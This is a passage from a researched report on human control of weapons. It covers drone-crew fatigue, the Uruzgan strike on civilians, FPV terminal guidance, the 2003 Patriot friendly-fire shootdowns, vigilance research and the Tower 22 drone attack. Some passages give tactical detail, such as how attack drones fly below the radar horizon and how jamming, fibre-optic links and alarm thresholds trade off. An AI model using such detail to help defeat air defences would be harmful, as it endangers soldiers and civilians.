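The averages also hide large differences between people. In *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*, 15 young men slept too little for several nights. Lapses changed markedly in the more vulnerable men and hardly at all in the others, partly because the researchers defined vulnerability by how many more lapses each man had at the end. Still, the spread resembles that among the soldiers in the Army's command vehicle, so a shift pattern that most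 of a squadron can tolerate may leave a few members unfit to fly.

### Surveys of Predator and Reaper crews

The Predator was the Air Force's first widely used armed drone, and the Reaper is its larger successor. The pilot works with a sensor operator, who aims the cameras and targeting laser, and a mission intelligence coordinator, who handles much of the message traffic.

An Air Force survey in 2006 found significantly more fatigue, emotional exhaustion and burnout among Predator crews than among the crews of other scarce, heavily used aircraft. The squadrons then changed their shift schedules, and Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues resurveyed the crews in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (2008). The results were "essentially unchanged", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*. Nearly half of the crew members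 were sleepy enough during the day that the researchers expected it to harm their performance and safety. Tvaryanas and colleagues attributed the fatigue more to understaffing than to the shift pattern.

The psychologist Wayne Chappelle and others at the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine ran larger surveys. One, from 2009 to 2011, covered 864 operators of the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The operators rated their stress from 0 to 10 and filled in questionnaires on "clinical distress", meaning depression, anxiety and other symptoms bad enough to interfere with work or family life. The figures below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and Live Science's *Drone Wars*.

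| Result | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High operational stress | Predator and Reaper pilots | 46% |
| High operational stress | Sensor operators | 41% |
| High operational stress | Intelligence coordinators | 39% |
| Clinical distress | Predator and Reaper operators | 17% |
| Clinical distress | Global Hawk operators | 25% |

The researchers linked the stress and exhaustion more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. This fits the distress rates, which were highest among operators of unarmed aircraft.

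In *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper “drone” operators*, Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues surveyed 1,094 operators with a standard burnout questionnaire that covers exhaustion, cynicism and sense of effectiveness at work. HuffPost reports that between 14% and 33% described extreme exhaustion and that many worked 50 hours a week or more. Tennies (2019), reviewing studies from 2009 to 2015, describes widespread burnout and distress among the intelligence staff who support the crews.

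These surveys are good evidence that crews were exhausted, but they relied on self-reports and did not count mistakes. An exhausted analyst may compensate by checking twice, and the command vehicle trial showed that someone who reports only slight symptoms may perform badly. Most of the figures are more than a decade old, and the Air Force has since retired the Predator. To link exhaustion to bad decisions, researchers would have to match crews' sleep records with their errors in identifying people, ideally in exercises where the right answer is known.

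### Thirty conversations at once

Even a rested operator can have too much information to follow. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) describes a 25-year-old lieutenant at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia who watched ten overhead screens for 12 hours a day. He followed up to 30 text chats at once, with a telephone at one ear and a spy-plane pilot's voice in the other.

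In Army tests that Shanker and Richtel mention, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them. Air Force and Army officials later blamed the same problem, information overload, for the Uruzgan strike.

### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They found the village deserted and intercepted radio calls for an attack on them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship had noticed vehicles a few miles to the north, heading toward the ground force.

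The three vehicles were carrying more than 30 unarmed civilians. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory lists students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, men looking for work in Iran, and people with medical appointments. A Predator followed the vehicles for more than three and a half hours, and at about 0845 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three. Village elders counted 23 dead, and US investigators counted 15 or 16.

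Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation, which produced about 2,000 pages of findings, interviews and transcripts. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the military's record of the radio traffic and cockpit conversations. Together these documents show who was watching and how they communicated.

| Who | Where | Could they see the vehicles? | Main channels |
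|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | Yes | Intercom, text chat, radio |
| Image analysts, known as screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | Yes | Text chat with the crew |
| Special Forces operations centre | Kandahar, Afghanistan | Yes, on a giant screen | Text chat, satellite phone, written reports |
| Ground commander and air controller | Khod, Afghanistan | No | Radio to the aircraft, satellite phone to Kandahar |

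The ground commander had to decide on the strike but could not see the vehicles. A warning from a screener passed through three people before it reached the commander. The screener typed it into the chat, and the intelligence coordinator, who according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain* sat in a different room from the pilot, read it out over the intercom. The pilot then chose what to radio to the air controller, the soldier at Khod who directed the aircraft, and the controller told the commander.

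### What happened to the word "children"

The screeners first reported a child at 0536. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the investigation at length and sets the screeners' chat messages beside the crew's conversation. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) follows the same exchanges through to the strike.

| Afghan time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot radioed to the ground |
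|---|---|---|
| 0536–0538 | At least one child, then two, by a red SUV | Two *possible* children, and a possible rifle in the other vehicle |
| 0540–0541 | A man helping a child into the back of the SUV | Potential use of human shields |
| 0738 | Two children | Two *possible* children, then "potential adolescents" in their early teens |

The sensor operator swore at the first report and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle, and asked why they had not said "possible". A minute later he added the word himself. He told McHale that the crew did this when passing on a call it was unsure of.

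The source of the message about human shields is harder to trace. The crew thought it saw a scuffle in the back of the pick-up, though this may have been the man helping a child. The pilot did not ask the screeners before making the call.

Two hours later, the air controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, the pilot settled on adolescents, and a screener agreed within a minute. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. As Holder points out, nothing on the ground had changed, but the people in the vehicles had become easier to attack.

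McHale concluded that the screeners' assessments could have prevented the strike, and that the crew's failure to pass them on was one of its direct causes. That may be too confident. The controller heard twice about possible children and did not ask either time whether the group might be families. A blunter message would have been harder to dismiss, but he might still have dismissed it.

A similar change of wording misled the helicopter crews. At about 0545, the ground commander declared an "AirTIC", an informal Special Forces term for a precautionary request for aircraft. The word "Air" was dropped as the request passed through headquarters, leaving "TIC", which stands for "troops in contact" and means that troops are exchanging fire with the enemy. The crews took off believing that Americans were already in a fight.

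### What the investigators blamed

McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He found that the crew had ignored or played down information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed two command posts for failing to analyse the situation for the ground commander. But the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that he cleared the screeners, telling the Army's special operations command that nothing they did or failed to do had contributed.

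U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) describes shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and ordered changes to training. The summary does not mention overload.

Officials gave that explanation to Shanker and Richtel about seven months later. They said the crew had to watch video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and lost track of the reports of children the way an office worker might miss an important email. An unnamed senior officer said the deaths would have been avoided "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

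The transcript does not support the comparison with a lost email, because the crew noticed the reports of children at once and argued about them for several minutes. The decision was not rushed either, since the crew had more than three and a half hours to reconsider. The second-in-command of the Special Forces team told McHale that over those hours their impression of an approaching enemy "kept on building, and building, and building".

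### Overload or eagerness

Nearly all of the crew's mistakes made the passengers seem more threatening. If overload alone had caused the errors, the crew should have lost inconvenient and welcome information about equally often. The crew doubted that children were present but quickly passed on the possible rifle. When the infrared camera showed cold spots on the men's chests, the pilot took these as a sign of weapons hidden under their clothes, so even the failure to see a gun became a reason for suspicion. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the crew took this as proof that they were Taliban.

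The air controller had also judged the vehicles hostile before the Predator crew became involved. At 0455, he described them as bad and told the gunship that "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage". He sent for the Predator to find weapons. Holder argues that everyone then concentrated on meeting the conditions for a lawful strike, such as weapons, men of fighting age and movement that looked like a military manoeuvre, and never seriously considered that the passengers might be civilians. Holder does not claim that the crew knew the truth and hid it.

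Article 36, which campaigns for meaningful human control, published Holder's study. The study covers a single incident, and Holder acknowledges that others may differ, but the transcript supports its main point. The crew spoke openly of wanting to strike, and one member said a truck would make a beautiful target. Some of the evidence counts against it. The ground commander waited for hours, for which McHale praised him, and at one stage the controller was preparing to fire in front of the vehicles to turn them back. This shows some restraint about when to use force, but not doubt about who was in the vehicles.

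Overload may still have made the bias worse. Sharkey argues that people with too much to follow tend to fall back on quick, automatic judgments, which favour what they already believe. A crew with fewer conversations to follow might have asked the screeners what a man helping a child into a car suggested about the passengers. The transcript does not rule this out, but it suggests that closing half the chat windows would not have been enough, because a rested crew with fewer messages to read would have had the same orders to look for weapons and the same controller telling them that the vehicles were hostile.

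Lost sleep is an even weaker explanation for what the Predator crew did. The events took place at night and in the early morning in Afghanistan, but the crew was in Nevada, twelve and a half hours behind. It began tracking the vehicles at about 4.40 in the afternoon, Nevada time, and the helicopters fired at about 8.15 in the evening. The crew may have been tired for other reasons, but it was not working at the time of day when the body clock makes people least alert.

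Shift work did more damage at the operations centre in Kandahar. The captain in charge that night had been in the post for three weeks and had little training. His commander rated him "barely adequate". The three more senior officers who could have stepped in were asleep, although the centre's director acknowledged that the risk was greatest between 0200 and 0600. The captain made no entry in the mission log for two hours after 0536, did not wake anyone and did not call a military lawyer. It was reasonable for his seniors to sleep, but failures of staffing and training, rather than an operator's exhaustion, left the centre's least experienced staff on duty at the most dangerous time.

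Of the three ways in which control can fail, Uruzgan is mainly an example of careful attention to a false picture. The crew was attentive, and it was not simply approving a machine's advice, since no machine had recommended the target. The ground commander had the authority to refuse and plenty of time, but he lacked the information to use either well.

Other drone strikes gave crews much less time to think. In April 2011, 29 minutes after an ambush on a platoon in Helmand began, Marines at a post called Alcatraz authorised a Predator pilot to shoot, and the missile killed two Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes how people at four sites, including an analyst in Indiana, exchanged voice and text messages during that half-hour. Haste is a more plausible cause of the Helmand strike than of the one in Uruzgan, where the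 crew watched for most of a working morning.

### Drone pilots at the front in Ukraine

Pilots of small first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine wear goggles that show the view from the drone, which they usually steer straight into the target. They work close enough to the front to be targets themselves, and the goggles can make them motion sick.

The sociologist Olga Matveieva and her colleague Vasil Navumau interviewed 12 drone operators serving in active combat. The Swedish Defence University's *Human in the Loop?* (2026), an announcement of a seminar on the work, summarises their findings. Most of the operators' work was maintenance, repair and coordination rather than attacks. They use a changing mixture of army drones, commercial models and equipment from volunteers, which they constantly have to adapt to jamming, damage and shortages. The whole system degrades when the operators are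 exhausted and becomes reliable again after they rotate out and recover.

The twelve interviews show why flying hours would be a poor measure of a pilot's fatigue. A pilot who has spent the night repairing a damaged drone may already be tired on the first flight of the day. But a sample this small cannot show how common exhaustion is, how much pilots sleep, or how many sorties they can fly in a day before they start choosing targets badly.

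Rotating crews requires replacements, and these are scarce. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a trainer from the Typhoon unit of Ukraine's National Guard said there was a shortage of pilots and an even greater shortage of motivated people. Training a beginner takes at least three months, partly because pilots must also be able to repair their drones. Tvaryanas and colleagues found the same problem in Predator squadrons. Ukrainian commanders face the added difficulty that they cannot rest a crew by moving it to a quieter shift if nobody else can hold that part of the front.

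### Terminal guidance and the power to abort

Automatic terminal guidance takes over the last part of an FPV drone's flight. Normally the pilot steers by live video until impact, but the signal may be blocked by jammers near the target, or by hills or buildings as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the picture is still good. Software on the drone then tracks that object through the camera and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses contact.

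Software that steers the drone during its approach makes the pilot's work easier when fatigue does the most harm. A lapse of half a second can ruin a manual approach, but it matters little once the software is steering. The pilot also needs less of the fine control that takes months to learn. Because each flight is easier, commanders who are short of pilots may be tempted to order more flights from each one, which would leave the pilots just as tired as before and with less time to look at each target.

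With terminal guidance, the pilot also decides earlier. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the pilot marks a vehicle at that distance, a civilian may walk up to it before the drone arrives, or a closer view may show that it is an ambulance.

As long as the video and control signal holds, the pilot is on the loop and can steer the drone away, provided the software accepts the command and the pilot is still watching. If the signal fails, nobody can call off the attack, and this is the situation armies want the software for. A manually flown drone that loses its signal also can't be recalled, but it usually misses its target.

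Jammers cannot block a fibre-optic cable, so the pilot of a drone that trails one can watch and steer until impact unless the cable breaks. Designers could program radio-controlled drones to turn away whenever they lose contact with the pilot. That would preserve the power to abort, but it would make the drones useless against a target protected by a jammer.

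## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the difficulty of watching automation

A Patriot battery is a US Army unit that fires missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. Its crew can let a computer decide when to fire and keep only the power to stop it. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Neither shootdown began with a crew overlooking something on its screen, though Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, complained of a "lack of vigilance" among the operators. Experiments since the 1940s have shown that vigilance does decline, with people who watch for rare signals missing more of them as time passes.

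### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery's computer keeps a running record, called a track, of the position and path of each object the radar detects. It classifies each track, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. To do this, it compares the object's flight profile with programmed criteria and checks for a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

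The engineering psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that what happens next depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, which puts the operator "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which puts the operator "on the loop". The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, objects that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence the computer's reasoning.

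Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step of an interception. After crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

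### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the second of a pair of Tornados was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Its flight profile now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on its display, coming directly towards the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. The missile instantly killed both men on board, whom the ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

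The computer had already counted the lack of an IFF reply when it classified the track, so the missing reply only looked like a second, independent piece of evidence. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

The crew had little else to check. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board of inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure on the jet would have disabled Mode 1 as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had no wider picture of the air traffic around it.

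The crew could have waited, and the board thought that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also criticised the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.

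### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look before any launch.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile, which Hawley's 2017 account describes as a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It fired a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found an F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* places the loss of the jet near Karbala and names the pilot who died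 as Lieutenant Nathan White.

| Setting | If nobody does anything | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Authorise a launch |
| Automatic, launchers ready | Launch | Halt the engagement or abort the missile |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | No launch | Return a launcher to ready, which sets off a launch |
| Weapon Safe, added after the war | No launch | Consent to a particular engagement |

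Putting the launchers on standby stopped the computer from firing by itself, but it also meant that a routine order to get ready would act as an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it.

Accounts of the second shootdown differ. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the computer misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a military finding that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures. The difference affects what the crew could have checked, since an IFF query might have exposed a misclassified jet but could not have exposed a false track, because nothing at that position would have replied.

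An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and a case of hindsight.

### Mackworth's clock

Vane asked the Army's psychologists in an email how to establish vigilance at the right time in a job that is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The classic research on this began during the Second World War, when the RAF worried that radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour session, or 48 among about 7,200 movements. Mackworth reported in 1948 that people missed about 15% of the double jumps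 in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

According to Warren Teichner's 1974 review, at least half of the vigilance decrement occurs in the first 15 minutes. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites a later review for the rule that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can write entries without thinking about what the entries mean.

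When Mackworth telephoned people partway through a session and asked them to do better, their performance recovered for a time, so tired eyes do not explain the decline. Part of the decline in such experiments comes from a change in expectations, since people who have seen few signals demand stronger evidence before they report one.

People find keeping watch hard work, even though it looks restful. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), a review by Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews, reports that people doing vigilance tasks typically rate their mental workload in the upper half of a standard NASA scale and feel more stressed afterwards. They have to compare each event with a signal held in memory, and they can't safely relax because the next signal may come at any moment. A dull watch can therefore tire even someone who slept well.

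### Four hours with little to do

Unlike someone watching a clock, the operator of an automated weapon also has to step in now and then. Mary Cummings and colleagues studied a task closer to weapon supervision in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Thirty people each spent four hours supervising a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets. Software planned most of the work, sometimes imperfectly, and the operator had to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

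On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer spent most of the session attending to the task. But the second-best, who regularly switched back to the screen, scored only 1% lower while distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third.

This makes distraction look less harmful than Mackworth's figures suggest, at least when a late response loses only a few points. A Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, so an operator who looked up every two minutes could miss that minute entirely. The participants also had to help software when it needed input, rather than recognise that a confident classification was wrong.

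### Real watches

Psychologists disagree about how far the laboratory results apply to trained crews. Robert Mackie questioned in 1987 whether the research was ready to guide remedies, because the tasks resembled few real jobs. Peter Hancock went further in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), arguing that experimenters largely create the decline in vigilance by imposing a tedious display on people who have no reason to care about it. Soldiers on watch have colleagues to talk to, other duties, and a strong reason to pay attention, since their lives may depend on it.

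Real signals are also much rarer than those in Mackworth's experiment, which could make the problem worse. Defense Science Board (2005), a report summary by a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counts nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, with up to 40 American Patriot units deployed. That is about one missile for every 130 days that a unit spent on watch, whereas Mackworth's subjects saw 24 signals an hour. A two-hour experiment can't show how months with almost no signals affect attention.

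The laboratory findings seem sound enough to justify short watches, but they explain little about the Tornado shootdown. Mackworth's subjects had to detect a faint event without help, while a computer detected the object for the Patriot crew and marked it with a symbol. The crew responded within a minute, but it needed to notice that the symbol was wrong, which takes knowledge as well as attention.

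### Hawley's argument about training

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 studying the shootdowns at Vane's request. It argued that when a computer handles every ordinary case, the operator's main task is to step in when the computer is wrong, which requires knowing how it classifies tracks and where it tends to fail. Drills in which the computer is always right teach none of this. A crew trained only on such drills will approve whatever the computer decides, so in Hawley's view the weapon is in effect fully automatic, even with people at the controls.

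The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and concluded that the Army's standard was too low for such a deadly weapon. The British board described the Tornado battery's crew as fully trained, which is compatible with the Army board's finding because the crew had met the Army's standard. That standard emphasised generic threats and did not prepare the crew to spot false alarms.

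The Army also had warnings from operational tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems in telling friend from foe. Hawley writes that after the 1991 war the Army reduced its crews' experience and training.

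*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites estimates that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert, and perhaps 10,000 hours to become a full expert. Army postings rarely left soldiers at the controls that long.

It is less clear how far training can solve the problem. Hawley now questions what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, because people are so poor at staying alert and keeping track of the situation. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, also call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea". They argue that automation has left air defence operators with minimal but impossibly complex roles. Better training could have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado a reason to doubt that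 Iraq was firing an anti-radiation missile, but it could not have supplied the missing link to headquarters.

The Army made some changes after the war. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, the setting that requires operators to consent to each engagement. Instructors now teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. But similar errors still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Because the soldiers were using real equipment, their errors are better evidence about Patriot crews than any clock experiment, though they point to inexperience more than to hours on watch.

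Requiring consent also has a drawback, because a large salvo could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. Hawley supports automatic operation against such a salvo. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The board still recommended more operator control, because coalition aircraft also flew some 41,000 sorties and even a very rare error could kill a friendly crew.

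### How much strain explains

The Tornado shootdown is closest to the first of the three ways control can fail, approval without checking. The crew had one check, the IFF query, but it repeated evidence that the computer had already used. Training and rules would have led the crew to fire on any track with that symbol and no reply, so its approval was a formality. American units fired in nine engagements against real missiles and in two against misidentified targets, so they caught none of the known errors. But that tally leaves out any false tracks that crews recognised and did not engage.

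In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director acted on mistaken beliefs, and the fatal mistake was about his own weapon rather than what was in the sky. He did not intend to approve a launch. The failure to abort came later, when the missile was already in the air.

Fatigue probably explains little of the Tornado's loss. The Patriot crew was on duty shortly before three in the morning, and fatigue may have made it less likely to question the symbol or call the neighbouring battery. But the British board did not include fatigue among its eight contributory factors, which ranged from classification criteria to aircraft routing. A rested crew with the same symbol, silence and training would very probably have fired too.

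Strain may have mattered more on 2 April. In a Washington Post story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told a reporter that he did not hold the soldiers responsible and knew "what the pressures of combat can do". Strain contributed to White's death if the tactical director knew that a ready launcher would fire by itself and forgot this under pressure, but if nobody had taught him, he would have given the same order even if calm and rested.

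## False alarms and the missed drone at Tower 22

In 2003, Patriot crews fired at friendly jets that their computers had marked as threats. Soldiers at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, made the opposite mistake on 28 January 2024. An unknown object appeared on their radar, nobody treated it as a threat, and four minutes later a drone hit the living quarters. Alert fatigue from earlier false alarms is a plausible explanation, but the published evidence does not establish it, and Army investigators found several other failures that could explain the missed drone equally well.

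### The night of the attack

The Washington Post (2025) obtained part of the Army's investigation, which runs to more than 4,500 pages. The Army withheld over half of the pages and redacted much of the rest. About 350 troops lived on the base. A night crew in the operations centre monitored intelligence reports and the air defence screens.

Shortly after 4 a.m., the crew received a report that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. The base's second-in-command told the crew to "stay vigilant". At 5.30, the crew was watching a US drone return from a surveillance flight. A minute later, the screen pinged to show an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew and the base's surveillance camera were still following the American drone as it came in to land. At 5.35, before anyone had told the base to take cover, people heard a whirring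 like a lawn mower and then an explosion.

The blast killed Staff Sergeant William Jerome Rivers and Sergeants Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett, and wounded more than 70 others.

The night shift was considered the most likely time for an attack, yet an enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer. Investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions" and was confused about who was responsible for what. They also called the base's battle drills inadequate and cited "cumulative exhaustion" among the night crew. The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight.

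The equipment was poor too. The crew could not tell from the radars whether an object was a drone. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters for the region, had denied the base a system to shoot drones down and a radar better at detecting them, so the crew had only electronic jammers. The Intercept's *American Base in Jordan Where Drone Killed 3 U.S. Troops* (2024) cites an airman who had served there in 2023 as saying that one radar, a 1960s design, was broken 80% of the time.

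Official explanations of the attack changed during the inquiry. The first reports, relayed in FLYING's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers*, blamed confusion with the returning American drone. A preliminary investigation then concluded that no sensor had detected the attacker, probably because it flew too low. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) explains that Iranian-made drones descend below 100 feet as they near a defended area, which keeps them under the radar horizon until they are very close. The full investigation found that an object had appeared on the radar and faulted the crew for failing to assess it. Crew members told investigators they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

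These differences affect how much blame can fall on the operators. If the radar never picked up the drone, even an alert crew would have missed it. This appears to have happened at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, when an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers. According to the Army report described in Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), no radar or other defence detected the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had spent more than two and a half hours in bunkers and had taken off their helmets after an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier. Soldiers at the port blamed commanders for ignoring warnings that it had little protection against drones. At Tower 22, by contrast, the crew had an object on the screen and four minutes to ask what it was.

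### One real alarm in 54

When threats are rare, even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a sensor catches 95% of hostile drones and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless tracks, such as birds, balloons and friendly aircraft. Suppose also that one track in 5,000 is hostile. Among 100,000 tracks, 20 are hostile and 99,980 are harmless. The sensor then raises:

- 0.95 × 20 = 19 real alarms
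- 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

That makes 1,019 alarms, of which 19, or about one in 54, are real. The sensor misses one hostile drone. If the radar picks up 1,000 tracks a night, the crew will face about ten false alarms a night and one hostile drone every five nights.

An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time. This would involve no more judgment than rubber-stamping every recommendation to fire, and a headquarters that tracked only the share of correct calls would not notice the problem until the first attack.

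The ratio depends strongly on how common attacks are. If one track in 50 were hostile, the same sensor would be right about two times in three. A crew therefore has more reason to trust an alarm after a credible warning of an attack, such as the one that reached Tower 22 at 4 a.m. But the crew there could use this only if someone told it what to do differently, and "stay vigilant" did not include an instruction to check every unknown track with the camera.

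### Fewer false alarms, more misses

A sensor usually gives each track a score, and any score above a threshold sets off an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but some hostile drones then no longer set off an alarm either. The table shows this trade-off for the same sensor and the same 100,000 tracks. It assumes that the scores of hostile and harmless tracks follow separate bell curves of the same width.

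| Threshold | Harmless tracks flagged | False alarms | Drones caught, of 20 | Drones missed | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 4,999 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1 in 253 |
| As in the example | 1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1 | 1 in 54 |
| High | 0.1% | 100 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 1 in 7 |
| Very high | 0.01% | 10 | 12 | 8 | about 1 in 2 |

With the very high threshold, the crew gets few alarms and about half of them are real, but eight of 20 drones arrive without warning. Only a better sensor or a second source of information can reduce both false alarms and missed drones at once.

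Pilots faced this trade-off when Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles in April 2024. The drones flew at about the speed of a fast car, and older radars filter out slow objects to avoid showing road traffic. The Royal Air Force could set its speed filter to zero, but its radars would then pick up everything that moved against the desert. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, British pilots relied on American aircraft with newer radars to point out the drones. The American pilots checked slow tracks against a map to rule out road traffic, then looked for headlights with an infrared camera.

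A second check of this kind can remove most false alarms. If a camera confirms 95% of the hostile drones in the example and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, the crew is left with 18 real alarms and ten false ones, but misses one more drone. This works only if the camera and the radar make different mistakes and the camera is available. At Tower 22, the camera was following the American drone during the critical minutes.

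The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. Firing a missile at a friendly aircraft is a disaster, while sending people to a bunker only interrupts their sleep and work. Tower 22's crew needed only to send people to bunkers, so it could have acted on quite weak evidence. But with ten false alarms a night, sounding the siren each time would make the base unlivable. *Defeating the Drones*, by Houston Cantwell of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, proposes three levels of alert. At the middle level, people put on helmets and body armour and watch the radar but carry on working.

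### What hospitals and security centres have measured

The best measurements of alert fatigue come from medicine. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a duplicate prescription, and the doctor can override the alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, Poly and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

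Many of the overrides were correct, so these figures alone do not prove that doctors had stopped paying attention. A doctor may already know, for example, that a patient tolerates a combination of drugs. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. The inappropriate ones are the concern, but an override rate counts both kinds together.

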